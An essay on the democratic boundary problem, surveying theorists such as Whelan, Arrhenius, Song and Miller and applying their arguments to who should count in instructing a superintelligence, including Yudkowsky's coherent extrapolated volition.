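Other democratic theorists answer the sceptic from history. Most democracies replaced governments that already ruled a definite population and gave most of it no say, so they did not begin by choosing a people from scratch. On this view, a democracy is legitimate because it corrects that wrong, and it should be judged against the regime it replaced rather than against a democracy with a perfectly chosen people. The regress may be logically sound, but democracies did not need to meet the standard it sets.

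This fits how the vote spread. In 1971 Swiss men voted by about two to one to let women vote in federal elections. It would be absurd to call the reform illegitimate because women couldn't vote in the referendum. Britain's 1918 reform, which gave the vote to men at twenty-one but to women only from the age of thirty, was progress at the time, though the same law would be a disgrace now.

By this standard, a vote of all living adults could do well compared with letting one company decide what the AI does, because it would give a say to billions more of the people who will live with the result. But the designers would also have to show that humanity's instruction improved on the world's existing governments. That would be much harder, because people in democracies already have some control over their own laws, and a worldwide majority could take it away.

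The historical view requires more than Rodin's does on behalf of beings with no vote. Its defenders want everyone permanently subject to a government to have an equal share in authorising what it does, and they expect each reform to leave room for the next. That is a reason to give children proxies, if proxies work, and to add digital minds, if they turn out to be the kind of being that can have a claim.

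It also counts against permanent decisions by a temporary majority. Suppose nine in ten people in a country share a religion and agree that only believers may vote. If belief later declines, a minority will hold all the power under a rule that most people once supported. The adults who ban settlement of other planets are in a similar position. They are a majority of today's adults, but within about a century nearly all of them will be dead, and almost everyone living under the ban will have had no vote on it. If the AI lets later generations repeal the ban, they will have the kind of remedy that excluded groups in states eventually used. If it does not, comparing the vote with a company's decision shows only that the vote was a better way to bind them.

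## The argument for taking boundaries as history left them

When Spain held free elections in 1977, after nearly forty years of dictatorship, the voters were citizens of the state Franco had ruled, and nobody first held a vote on who was Spanish. Some theorists think democracies are right to accept inherited boundaries, because democratic theory offers no better ones. If so, perhaps the makers of a superintelligence could also adopt an inherited constituency without having to show that it is the correct one.

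Miller describes this as the conservative response to the boundary problem, though he rejects it. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Democratic theory cannot say where the boundary of a people ought to lie.
2. People have to make decisions together anyway, so they need some boundary.
3. Any new boundary would be as arbitrary as the present one.
4. Changing a boundary is costly.
5. So people should keep the boundaries they have.

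The argument for keeping boundaries as history left them depends on change being disruptive. If two lines are equally arbitrary and switching between them disrupts nothing, people have no reason to prefer the existing one. But states build courts, pensions and land registers around their borders, and moving a border disrupts all of them.

In *Individual rights and the democratic boundary problem*, Cabrera (2014) counts Whelan, Dahl and the economist Joseph Schumpeter among those who would accept boundaries as they find them, partly because extending them would cause complications. Cabrera also illustrates the common-sense view that existing members decide who else may join. In 2009 Barack Obama urged the European Union to admit Turkey, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, replied that this was for the member states to decide.

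### What Whelan concluded

Whelan's own conclusion is more modest than this argument. In a passage that Song quotes, Whelan calls the boundary problem "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". At the end of the essay, which Arrhenius quotes at more length, Whelan writes that philosophers and activists often present democracy as the only foundation of legitimate government and the only legitimate way to make binding public decisions. The boundary problem shows that democracy has limits, and Whelan hopes that admitting this will help in "moderating the sometimes excessive claims that are made in its name".

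This is advice about what democrats should claim and does not tell anyone to keep a particular border. Whelan considered the rule that existing states settle who votes, but pointed out that it gives no guidance when people dispute the border itself. In Northern Ireland, for example, Unionists and nationalists disagreed about which state the territory should belong to, so telling them to count the people of the existing state would only have restated the Unionist position.

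Other theorists have come closer to the conservative view. Dahl wrote in 1989 that democratic ideas do not definitively settle who the people are. Näsström (2007), in *The Legitimacy of the People*, quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who says that historical chance settles the boundaries of political communities, normally through the outcomes of wars and civil wars.

### How far a people may define itself

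Saying that democratic theory gives no definitive answer could mean that it cannot identify a single correct boundary, or it could mean that it cannot rule any boundary out. Schumpeter accepted the second, much stronger claim in 1942. In Song's quotation, he suggests that we must leave every people to define itself. A strongly religious country may consider dissenters unfit to vote, an anti-feminist country may consider women unfit, and a race-conscious country may apply a racial test. In Schumpeter's view, observers may disapprove of these beliefs but should not call the countries undemocratic.

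Arrhenius explains that Schumpeter arrived at such a permissive idea of democracy by looking for what the states then called democracies had in common. He found that politicians competed for votes much as firms compete for customers, and that anyone was free to enter the competition in the sense that anyone is free to start a textile mill. In 1942 people commonly called Switzerland and the United States democracies, although Swiss women could not vote in federal elections and the southern states kept most black citizens from the polls. A definition based on that usage could therefore hardly require a wide franchise.

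Dahl thought Schumpeter's standard led to absurd results. By that standard, Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Dahl also insisted that the American South was undemocratic towards the black people it excluded, which is a different criticism from saying that its views about race were wrong.

Schumpeter did set one condition: the society must accept the reasons for an exclusion. But that raises the question of who belongs to the society. If it includes the people who are left out, the South fails the condition, because black southerners never agreed that they were unfit to vote. If it doesn't, five generals could seize a country, agree that only generals are fit to vote, and count as a democracy.

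Dahl's two positions are consistent, because democratic values can rule out many boundaries without selecting one. But this weakens the conservative argument, which claims that any new boundary would be as arbitrary as the old one. That claim is plausible only if nobody can compare boundaries at all. When South Africa gave all its adults the vote in 1994, for example, the new boundary was less arbitrary than the old one.

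### Democracy as a method and as an ideal

Arrhenius thinks that Whelan confuses democracy as a practical method of making decisions with democracy as an ideal of how people should share power.

If democracy is a method, it serves some further aim, and that aim can determine who takes part. A utilitarian would give votes to whichever group's participation led to the most welfare. A follower of Rawls would look for the electorate that best protected basic liberties, equal opportunity and the worst-off. Voting's inability to determine who gets to vote is then no objection to it, because nobody expected it to do so. If democracy is instead an ideal, Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle already offers a promising answer to who should take part.

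Whelan had objected that people would first have to vote on who is affected, which starts the regress. In a 2004 draft, Arrhenius replied that no vote is needed. To find out whom a decision affects, we need a theory of people's interests and evidence about the decision's consequences. Democrats need not vote on what it is to be affected, just as utilitarians do not vote on what well-being is.

Arrhenius also uses an invented case to argue against relying on existing borders. The US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill and injure several people. It could hold the test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout over Mexicans alone. It holds a referendum, and a large majority of its citizens choose the border. If existing states settle who votes,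 this decision has no democratic fault. In the draft, Arrhenius adds that on that assumption it would even be more democratic than choosing Nevada, since the Mexicans' views should count for nothing.

Sweden, for example, built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had hardly any say in it, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant.

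A defender of existing borders could answer that the nuclear test is wrong because the United States has no right to poison Mexicans, whoever votes for it. Giving Mexicans a vote might not even protect them, because Americans outnumber them by about 340 million to 130 million. Protection from fallout has come mostly from agreements between governments, such as the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing in the atmosphere. This seems a good answer, but it implies that history alone doesn't make a border acceptable. Rights and treaties must also limit what the majority inside may do to the people outside.

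Cabrera raises a different difficulty, which is that a decision's effects depend partly on who made it and what they put on the agenda. In the nuclear case, the Mexicans have a claim only because American officials put the border site on the ballot. If the officials had offered a choice between two deserts far from Mexico, the principle would have given Mexicans no say, and the officials would still have held their positions because of the inherited border. So the principle works better for correcting an existing boundary than for replacing it.

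Whelan's point also remains a practical problem. The Unionist and the nationalist could both accept Arrhenius's principle and still disagree about whose interests matter, and somebody would have to rule on that without a vote authorising them to do so. But the conservative argument requires the stronger claim that democratic values give no reason to prefer one boundary to another, and the nuclear case suggests that they do give such a reason.

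### Governments have histories too

Näsström objects to the appeal to history itself by applying the same reasoning to governments. Suppose someone argued that legitimate government is a fiction because power struggles and civil wars settle who rules, and that we should therefore stop asking whether any government is legitimate. Most people would find this odd, if not undemocratic, and it reminds Näsström of what early conservatives said against the idea of a social contract. Yet many liberal theorists accept the same reasoning about who belongs to the people.

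They might reply that the cases differ because a people, once it exists, can judge its government, whereas no earlier group exists to judge the people. They can therefore accept the people as they find it and still demand a great deal of its rulers. The lack of an earlier group explains why a vote cannot authorise the first list of voters, but it doesn't show that history can. Few democrats would accept a family's three generations of rule over a country as a reason to let it continue.

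Näsström thinks the lack of a final answer is useful, because people who are left out can always make a new claim to be let in. Beckman and colleagues reject this view. Miller has the more practical worry that a democracy needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions over time, and could not have one if every boundary were constantly in dispute.

But Miller doesn't think stability requires keeping every border, since some new borders have helped democracy. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 after a referendum in which fewer than 200 people voted against separation, and both countries became stable democracies. The mostly French-speaking Jura separated from the Swiss canton of Bern in 1979 and became its own canton.

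A reform can also improve on an existing boundary without moving it. Cabrera reports Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's proposal that foreigners elect a share of each country's representatives, based on the size of its economy. The share for the United States would be about 27 per cent. No exact figure is uniquely justified, just as no exact voting age is. But an American legislature choosing a nuclear test site would then have to deal with members elected by foreigners, which would probably be better than ignoring the Mexicans.

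Conservatives can still point out that redrawing a border sometimes goes terribly wrong. The partition of India in 1947 drove more than ten million people from their homes, and hundreds of thousands died. People seldom know in advance whether a new border will turn out more like Norway's or India's. So a careful conservative could give up the claim that all boundaries are equally arbitrary, and say only that an existing boundary should stand until someone shows that changing it is worth the harm and the risk. That is a much better argument, and it does favor existing borders, but it only works where people already have a boundary to keep.

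### What a superintelligence's constituency could inherit

A superintelligence has no existing electorate, so designers would not be abandoning anything by choosing one list of who counts over another. If all the lists were equally arbitrary, the conservative argument would give no reason to prefer any of them. Schumpeter's view that every people may define itself would then allow every developer to define humanity.

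Taking things as history left them could have an even worse result. A few companies, and the governments with power over them, now control the most capable AI systems. A developer could keep the decision for itself and say that it was merely accepting the decision-makers it had found. Näsström thought people would reject this reasoning if anyone applied it to governments, and here it would concern a system that might become more powerful than any government.

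Designers who want humanity to decide therefore have to take a boundary from somewhere else, such as from states or from who happens to be alive.

#### Borrowing from states

Designers could combine the electoral registers of the world's states. Many countries let people challenge mistakes in the register. A combined list would also put Americans and Mexicans in the same electorate. The European Parliament, which voters from the member states have elected directly since 1979, is a partial precedent. But those states joined the European Union by treaty, gave it limited powers and kept the right to leave, as Britain did in 2020. A superintelligence's constituency might have none of these features.

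The combined list would also use each state's exclusions for a purpose they were never meant to serve. Some American states bar certain people with past felony convictions from voting. Legislators wrote those rules for elections such as a governor's, without considering who should help to settle the future of the species. The practical reasons for leaving a border alone do not apply here either. Redrawing the border between France and Belgium would be disruptive, but designers could add a stateless person to a world list without moving any court or land register.

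Designers would also have to decide whether to count states or people, since history has left both ways of counting. In the United Nations General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, so the 97 least populous could form a majority while representing fewer than one in twenty of the world's people. The European Parliament compromises between the two by giving Malta 6 seats and Germany 96, so a person in Malta has roughly nine times as much representation as a person in Germany. Politicians negotiated those numbers, and designers who chose a similar compromise for the whole world would be drawing a new boundary rather than inheriting one.

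The registers might not stay as history left them either. Suppose designers announce that every registered voter will count equally. A country with 60 million adults and 40 million children could then increase its weight by two-thirds by registering everyone from birth. Whoever drew the old boundaries could not have been trying to influence an AI, but that advantage disappears once governments can change the registers with the AI in mind. Designers could prevent this by using the registers as they stood before the announcement, but they would then have to show that they had not picked a date that suited them.

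#### Borrowing from the fact of being alive

A list of everyone alive depends less on governments, because no war settled who would be on it and a state cannot remove people by refusing them citizenship. The list is also much harder to rig at short notice.

The group of all living people has no political history. Nobody has ever voted, paid taxes or gone to court simply as one of the living, so no institutions have grown up around that group, and using another list would not require dismantling any. Whether someone is alive is a matter of fact, but so is whether they are over six feet tall. Designers who choose the living therefore need some further reason, perhaps that this list stands out or that the living have the strongest claims, and they are then no longer relying on a boundary inherited from history.

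The list would also allow a case like Arrhenius's nuclear test in which the fallout lands in another century. Suppose the AI asks everyone alive to choose between two ways of disposing of dangerous waste. One would cost each of them a little money, and the other would be free, but the waste would leak in two hundred years and kill a million people. If they choose the free method, and the list settles whose views count, the decision has no democratic fault. The Mexicans at least have a government that could protest or negotiate a treaty, while the victims of the leak would have none for another two centuries. Many people care about later generations and might well pay for the safer method, but the victims would still depend on the voters' goodwill, just as the Mexicans did.

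If the instruction is single and irreversible, someone also has to choose the day on which the list is drawn up. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so lists made a year apart would differ by some 190 million names. A state's electorate changes constantly too, but a state holds another election a few years later.

#### Claiming less for the vote

Whelan's advice to claim less for democracy applies whether designers borrow their list or invent one. Suppose an AI followed the vote of every registered adult in the world. Its developer could truthfully say that those adults had chosen the instruction, but should not say that humanity had authorised it, because the vote did not settle who counted as humanity. And if a vote is not the only thing that can make a decision legitimate, winning one does not by itself justify everything the AI then does. The developer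 would still have to justify the instruction to people not on the list, by showing that it respected their rights or served their interests.

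## The argument that fixed boundaries make democracy work

Defenders of existing borders can argue that people govern themselves as equals only in a group that stays much the same from one decision to the next, and that states, however they got their shapes, now contain such groups. Song and Miller both make arguments of this kind, which don't require every other border to be equally arbitrary. If they are right, a border that began as an accident can still deserve respect because of what people have built inside it. Humanity as a whole has built much less together, so this defence would extend to the group a superintelligence defers to only if the AI could make up for this.

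### Equality and solidarity

Song starts from the idea that nobody is intrinsically superior to anyone else. Democracy is a way for people who accept this to make decisions together. Song therefore calls political equality a constitutive condition of democracy, meaning that it is part of what democracy is, much as having rules is part of what a game is.

Political equality in this sense requires more than giving everyone a vote. Song holds a deliberative view of democracy, in which people offer reasons that others with different religions and moral outlooks could accept, and may change their minds before they vote. They therefore need freedom of religion and of speech in general, as well as the right to vote, and roughly equal chances to use these rights. A night cleaner and a retired lawyer each have one vote, but the lawyer probably has more money, understands policy debates better and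 has more time to follow them. Lack of time also weakens people's motivation to take part.

Solidarity means that people give some weight to each other's interests even when they don't benefit from doing so. Song thinks it helps people become political equals, though it is not part of the definition of democracy. Someone who gives up a strongly held position so that the group can agree expects others to do the same another time. Solidarity also makes richer people more willing to pay for programmes they will probably never use, such as food stamps, which help poorer people take part in politics. Self-interest can support unemployment insurance, since almost anyone might lose a job, but Song doubts it can support much redistribution to people who are already worse off.

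### Too many people, or different people every time

Song uses these conditions to criticise the all-affected and all-subjected principles. A powerful country's decisions and the threat of its force affect people almost everywhere, so both principles tend towards a worldwide electorate. The political theorist Robert Goodin accepts this result for the all-affected principle. Because a decision's effects depend partly on who makes it, he would include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which means practically everyone on every question.

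Song objects that a world electorate would be too big, because as a group grows, each voice counts for less and the bonds between members weaken. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the same in the eighteenth century. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, perhaps because voters there think their vote might decide the result and parties have fewer people to mobilise for each seat. But this is weak evidence against a world electorate, because turnout differs mostly between very small countries and all the others. It doesn't show that eight billion people would do much worse than India's 1.4 billion.

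Koenig-Archibugi, who proposed giving foreigners a share of each country's representatives, has argued from statistical research that a country's size matters little to how democratic it is. In what was then the most comprehensive study, larger countries scored better on two well-known measures of democracy. Song replies that such measures set too low a standard. One of them, Polity IV, rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, when no Swiss woman could vote, and counts a franchise as democratic once it covers a fifth of the population. An index that ignores the exclusion of half the adults can't show much about political equality. But this reply only removes evidence against Song's view. Song's own case rests mainly on the plausible idea that eight billion people would find it hard to listen to one another or care how the others fared.

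Supporters of the two principles could avoid a worldwide electorate by including only the people whom a particular decision affects or coerces. Membership would then change with every decision, as Dahl and Whelan had objected. One group might set fishing quotas and a different one might approve a flood barrier. Song thinks this instability would damage democracy in two ways. First, someone would have to work out who belonged each time. Courts do something similar when they decide who can claim for an injury, but the task is much harder for policies that cross borders, and people might argue more about who should vote than about the policy. Second, the groups would break up before their members could become more equal. People who will never decide anything together again have little reason to share resources, or to give way now in the hope that others will give way later.

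A list of everyone alive would largely meet the stability objection, because nearly the same people would decide every question, but the size objection would still apply in full. Pellegrino (2018), in *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy. Some qualms*, draws a similar distinction in reply to the political theorist Rainer Bauböck, who thinks democracy needs bounded peoples. Bauböck argued that groups formed around affected interests would be too short-lived to set their own agenda, and Pellegrino answers that this doesn't explain why a single worldwide people couldn't set one. Bauböck also observed that a polity of all humans would still have a boundary, since it would exclude other animals. So humanity could be a fixed and bounded constituency, but it is unclear whether its members could also be political equals.

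### What a state gives its members

Song gives three grounds for making the territorial state the unit of democracy. The first is that the state enforces people's rights. Without a common authority, people disagree about what rights they have and when someone has violated them, and some people ignore even the rights everyone agrees on. A state has a legislature to define rights, courts to settle disputes and police to enforce the result.

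States have also become places where people trust each other. The sociologist Charles Tilly described trust as putting something valuable at risk of other people's misconduct, mistakes or failures. A worker who pays into a public pension for forty years takes this risk, and so has a strong reason to care how well the government works. Song thinks people are more likely to trust one another, and to take part in politics, when they share lasting institutions and a political culture.

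The third reason is that representatives need to know in advance whom they answer to. A member of parliament for Leeds knows that people in Leeds can vote for someone else next time. A delegate who represented whoever the next decision affected wouldn't know whom to consult or who might vote them out.

Song's argument does not favour existing states just because they exist, as Song explicitly says. States do these jobs by historical accident, but the jobs matter morally. Song accepts that there may be good arguments for moving a border, for instance to put right a historical injustice or to help a minority that always loses. Song would also consider giving resident foreigners the vote, as long as this did not undermine political equality among existing citizens. If another institution came to do the state's work better, Song's reasoning would support that institution.

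### Twenty votes and one

In 2009 Miller argued that the right boundary depends partly on whether one has a liberal or a more radical conception of democracy. In his 2020 article he relies on political equality and solidarity, which he thinks both sides should accept, and explains why equality needs a stable group. Miller defines influence as the capacity to shift a decision in the direction one favours. People can't have equal influence over a single decision, because the majority usually gets what it wants and the minority gets nothing. But over many decisions, each member can expect to win some.

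Suppose five people vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to vote either way, whatever the others do. Ana, one of the five, loses when at least three of the other four disagree with her. That happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely ways the others can vote, so she loses about 31 per cent of the time. Over 20 votes, she has about a 2 per cent chance of losing more than half and less than a one in ten billion chance of losing them all.

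Majority rule helps to produce this result. If one of the five decided everything, that person would always win and the others would win half the time, for an average of 60 per cent. Under majority rule each member wins about 69 per cent of the time. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, showed that no rule for yes-or-no decisions is more responsive, on average, to members' preferences. When the number of members is odd, no other rule does as well.

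Larger groups give each member less protection in any one vote, but a series of votes still helps a great deal. The table compares Ana with someone in a worldwide electorate of 8.2 billion, again assuming that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

| Number of votes | Chance that one of five people loses them all | Chance that one of 8.2 billion people loses them all |
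|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | Just under 50% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 113,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in 13 billion | About 1 in 1 million |

If the 8.2 billion voted 20 times, probably fewer than 8,000 of them would lose every vote, whereas about 4.1 billion would lose if they voted only once.

Miller's argument also has a gap. He says that over a series each member can expect to be influential more often than not. Ana wins more often than not, but her vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens 38 per cent of the time. The rest of her wins would have happened without her. In an electorate of millions, a voter almost never changes a result but still gets their way about half the time. So a series offers most people a fair share of the outcomes they want, which is worth having but is less than influence.

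The example depends on people voting independently, and real voters often don't. If three of the five always vote together, and the other two always want the opposite, the two lose every time. Unionists won all twelve elections to the Northern Ireland Parliament between 1921 and 1969, so decades of voting did little to protect the nationalist minority. Miller admits that his argument fails in such cases. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that when people's preferences are correlated, another rule can sometimes be better than majority rule for everyone, judged before any of them knows which option they will prefer.

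Miller's remedy is to draw boundaries around people whose interests are interlinked. He borrows the idea of a "common world" from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, meaning a group in which nearly everyone's fundamental interests depend on nearly everyone else's. Miller thinks a permanent majority is unlikely to form in such a group. That seems too optimistic if the links are only economic, since unionists and nationalists shared an economy and still voted as two blocs. But he counts cultural interests too, and says a majority that decides every cultural question in its own favour fails the test of political equality. He cares less about a border's accidental origin than about whether the people it now encloses pass that test.

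A series of votes protects people only if the decisions are of roughly similar importance. If Ana wins nineteen votes about street lighting and loses one about an irreversible instruction to a superintelligence, her nineteen wins do little to offset the loss. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* describes setting a model's baseline safety constitution as a single decision that affects a broad constituency. People who lose the vote on a founding instruction of that kind cannot expect later wins to make up for it.

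### Where solidarity comes from

Miller argues that solidarity leads people to obey laws they dislike, because they expect others to do the same. A democracy needs this willingness because it can't rely mainly on force. Solidarity also makes majorities reluctant to impose divisive policies, so they look for decisions that everyone can reasonably accept.

Song and Miller differ over nationality. Miller has long defended it as a source of solidarity, and Song cites his 1995 book *On Nationality* for the view that only a shared national culture can hold a democracy together. Song shares his concern about size but does not accept nationality as the only or main source of solidarity. People might instead be united by loyalty to certain principles, as Habermas thinks, or by a commitment to carry on a shared history, as the philosopher Charles Taylor suggests. In his 2020 article, Miller leaves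 the question more open. Some think almost any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating for long enough, while others think its members must share an identity before politics begins. He suggests that the more deliberation people expect of a democracy, the more they will want its members to share an identity from the start.

This disagreement matters for a worldwide constituency. If cooperation produces solidarity, its members might develop it over several generations of deciding things together. If solidarity requires a shared culture first, they have much less to start from. They are all human, but so far that has rarely been enough to make people willing to pay high taxes for strangers on another continent.

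In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini doubts that democracy needs solidarity. Most democracies are too large for their citizens to feel much for each other, and an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a rich banker in Madrid. Valentini thinks some mutual trust and agreement on basic principles are enough. India and Canada have remained democracies even though their people have very different languages and religions.

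The two sides are closer than they look, because Song defines solidarity modestly, as giving others' interests some weight. A Spaniard can do that for a banker by obeying tax laws that treat them both fairly. Valentini also agrees with Song and Miller that the world does not yet have enough trust or agreement for a worldwide democracy to work, but they disagree about whether one ever could. Pellegrino likewise argues that people's stronger feelings for their fellow citizens are a product of history and can change. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls global solidarity impossible, but it doesn't help designers who need a constituency before that change happens.

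### What a superintelligence could supply

#### Enforcement

A superintelligence could do much of the state's enforcement work without borders. Valentini imagines a democratic world body for managing climate change. In this scenario, Bangladesh and the Maldives are about to disappear under the sea, and the members vote to hold polluters responsible, which obliges the United States to accept millions of refugees. Valentini expects that the United States would refuse, but a superintelligence might carry out the decision anyway.

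But Song's state also settles what rights people have, and someone would have to do that for the AI. The AI might choose a good list of rights itself and protect them better than any government has. Pellegrino thinks this would still fall short of democracy, and gives the example of a scientist who uses a device to make someone want an ice cream. The person may have been about to want one anyway, but the choice is not fully free because the scientist's will is among its causes. On this view, a wise and kind autocrat degrades people even by giving them exactly what they would have chosen. An AI could therefore protect the rights that democracy needs without giving anyone a part in making the rules.

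A superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation, so a majority would also lose a practical reason to avoid decisions that a large minority hates. Only the majority's solidarity or limits built into the AI would then protect the outvoted minority.

#### Trust

An AI might replace some of the trust that people need to bargain. Suppose one region agrees to give up a mineral claim now in return for help with flooding in thirty years. Today its people would have to trust politicians who are not yet in office. A reliable AI could guarantee that the help arrived, translate between the negotiators, and check what they told each other.

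But a guarantee of this kind doesn't make people care about each other. The richer region might keep every promise and still refuse to help a poor one that had nothing to trade. The AI could carry out redistribution once people had agreed to it, but Song wanted solidarity partly so that they would agree. People would also have to trust the AI before it had any record of keeping such promises, which puts them in a worse position than citizens who have watched their courts and pension funds operate for decades.

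#### Known representatives

Representatives can know whom they answer to without a territorial border, as long as there is a fixed list of constituents. Officials could divide the world's population into constituencies by place, language or lottery. But at the United Kingdom's ratio of one member of parliament for about every 105,000 people, 8.2 billion people would need an unwieldy assembly of nearly 80,000 representatives. A superintelligence might make such an assembly manageable, or consult everyone directly.

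Voters also need to be able to punish representatives who let them down. A representative who helps write one irreversible instruction may never face another election that matters. The problem is worse for young children and future people, because whoever speaks for them would be accountable to other people.

#### Equal influence

An AI could do more to reduce two causes of unequal influence that Song describes. It could explain a proposal to every voter in their own language and at whatever length they liked, and it might make everyone secure enough to have time for politics. The night cleaner would then be much better able to take part. But if a single AI advised all the voters, it could influence the result more than any of them, even without trying to persuade anyone.

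A single instruction would not give voters the protection of a series of decisions, however well informed they were. Miller allows that a single decision can sometimes be a compromise that moves a little towards what each person wants. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* sets a similar aim for democratic alignment, which is to rank the options as closely as possible to people's own rankings while protecting minority views. Compromise could work well for dividing up resources, because everyone can get part of what they asked for. It would work less well for a question such as whether to create digital minds at all, where half the people might regard any compromise as a complete defeat. Designers could instead let the constituency give many smaller instructions, none of which closed off later ones. That would restore much of the protection in the table, provided the same people did not lose every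 time.

### Using these arguments for humanity

The political theorists Song and Miller accept boundaries with accidental origins when the people inside can govern themselves as equals, and both would consider changing a boundary that prevents this. Their view therefore does not imply that any agreed list will do for a superintelligence. A designer who relied on them would have to show that a list of everyone alive, for example, could do for its members what a reasonably good state does for its citizens.

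Song and Miller also prefer many bounded peoples to one worldwide constituency. Song rejects a world state and would rather have governments use treaties to limit the harm they do to outsiders. Song also considers ways to give outsiders a voice without merging electorates, such as having Britain and France exchange a few seats in their parliaments, or having randomly chosen Americans and Mexicans meet to discuss migration and recommend policies. Miller has suggested that representatives of an affected country could speak, but not vote, in another country's legislature. He also thinks that rules states negotiate with each other can be legitimate even if nobody elected the body that made them, and he doubts that democratising the United Nations would lead to good decisions.

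Their arguments therefore best fit an arrangement in which each people instructs the AI about its own affairs and governments negotiate over anything that affects everyone. In those negotiations, powerful states could bargain for more than their share, and dictators would speak for people who never chose them. But neither author's view would make a vote of all humanity the obvious replacement.

Miller makes one suggestion that could support a single human constituency. He says that two political units might merge if their interests are so intertwined that neither can decide anything without seriously affecting the other. A superintelligence could put every country in that position, because an instruction from any one of them might change life in all the rest. Developers could fairly cite Miller to argue that such dependence is a reason to decide together. They would still have to meet his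 other condition, that the people in the merged unit can live as political equals, and one irreversible vote among eight billion strangers would give those people little chance to do so.

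## Everyone alive today as the agreed constituency

One irreversible vote among strangers may be a poor way to consult humanity. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligence would instead model each person's mind, estimate what that person would want if they knew more, had thought more and had the character they wish they had, and act where those estimated wishes agree. People who had never heard of the plan would take part as fully as anyone else.

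The AI would still need to know whose minds to model, and Yudkowsky proposes everyone alive. He defends this partly as the right choice and partly as the one people are most likely to agree on, but these two reasons do not always support including the same people.

### How CEV would use a list

The AI would consider how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that a strong, settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference among 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page by Yudkowsky on a reference website, adds that the AI should leave things alone where people's wishes do not agree. For example, it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would never agree on them, but nearly everyone would want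 it to prevent their extinction.

Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. In 2004 he proposed that programmers start with the billions of people then alive and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. But he also wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the choice of the first group would matter a great deal, because its members would decide about every later one.

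Yudkowsky also wanted a list that gave people no reason to fight over the AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence, feared their own mistakes, and asked themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same job. The American would ignore advice to include only Muslims, so the best they can do is tell him to include everyone. Yudkowsky thinks that if they would want him to follow that advice, they should follow it too.

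This test rules out lists that favour the programmers who draw them up. But it doesn't single out people alive today, because "every human who ever lived" and "every being that can suffer" don't favour the programmers either.

### Animals, the dead and the powerless

Arbital gives three replies to people who would include other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake that nobody could later undo. If including them is right, people who thought about it for long enough would conclude that it was, and the AI would then do it on their behalf. Second, nobody knows what an extrapolated cow would want. It might want a world in which some animals rule over others and make them suffer. Third, some people do not care about animals and could fairly object if programmers reduced their influence to give some to animals. People who do care could use some of their own influence to protect them.

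Arbital concedes that the first two replies, which are about getting the right answer, prove too much, because programmers could also use them to exclude everyone but themselves. They could argue that strangers' wishes might turn out to be horrifying, and that if it is right to include strangers, the programmers' own extrapolated wishes would lead the AI to do so. Only the third reply, which is about bargaining, explains why the list should include all humans and no one else. Other people can support the project, allow it or fight it, while nonhuman mammals can't.

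Yudkowsky treats intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe the same way. Their values might be as alien as those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive. Humans could still choose to take these beings' wishes into account, but the beings are not here to withdraw their support if humans don't.

Leaving out the dead is harder to justify on grounds of correctness, because they were human and some of them helped with the work. Arbital mentions I. J. Good, the mathematician who in the 1960s described machines that could design better machines. It replies that the living are a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process. They could include the physicist Leo Szilard if a large majority of their extrapolated wishes favoured it, and Szilard can't complain if they don't. This reply depends almost entirely on bargaining.

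Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot withdraw their support, but Yudkowsky includes them for four reasons. Ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring the dead, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The last two are bargaining reasons, though an uncontacted tribe has few relatives who could object. The first two are about fairness, but the second, living in that future, applies equally to a child born next year and to many animals.

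Yudkowsky appeals to fairness to include powerless humans and to bargaining to exclude animals. People often draw boundaries for mixed reasons like these, and a compromise doesn't need a single principle. But someone who defends limiting the constituency to everyone alive today as a compromise cannot also claim that those left out have no grounds for complaint.

Including infants in the constituency does not settle what they would want. Yudkowsky noted in 2004 that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. If an AI extrapolated the infant's mind too literally, it might arrive at an extremely clever infant instead of the adult the parents expect. Programmers would have to decide what kind of growing up to assume, which would give them much the same power over children's influence as proxies would have if they voted on children's behalf.

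### Other circles people could draw

Yudkowsky calls everyone alive today a Schelling point, or focal point. A commenter on the Arbital page disagrees and lists several alternatives. A democrat might give equal weight to each living person, while someone else might include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter thinks none of these is a strong focal point, and certainly none is strong enough to stop people arguing for another.

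The choice of constituency would greatly change who has influence. If influence followed wealth, the poorer half of the world's adults would have about 2 per cent of it, and the richest tenth about three-quarters. If everyone who had ever lived counted equally, people alive today would have about 7 per cent, since roughly 117 billion people have been born so far. If future generations were also included, people alive today might have far less.

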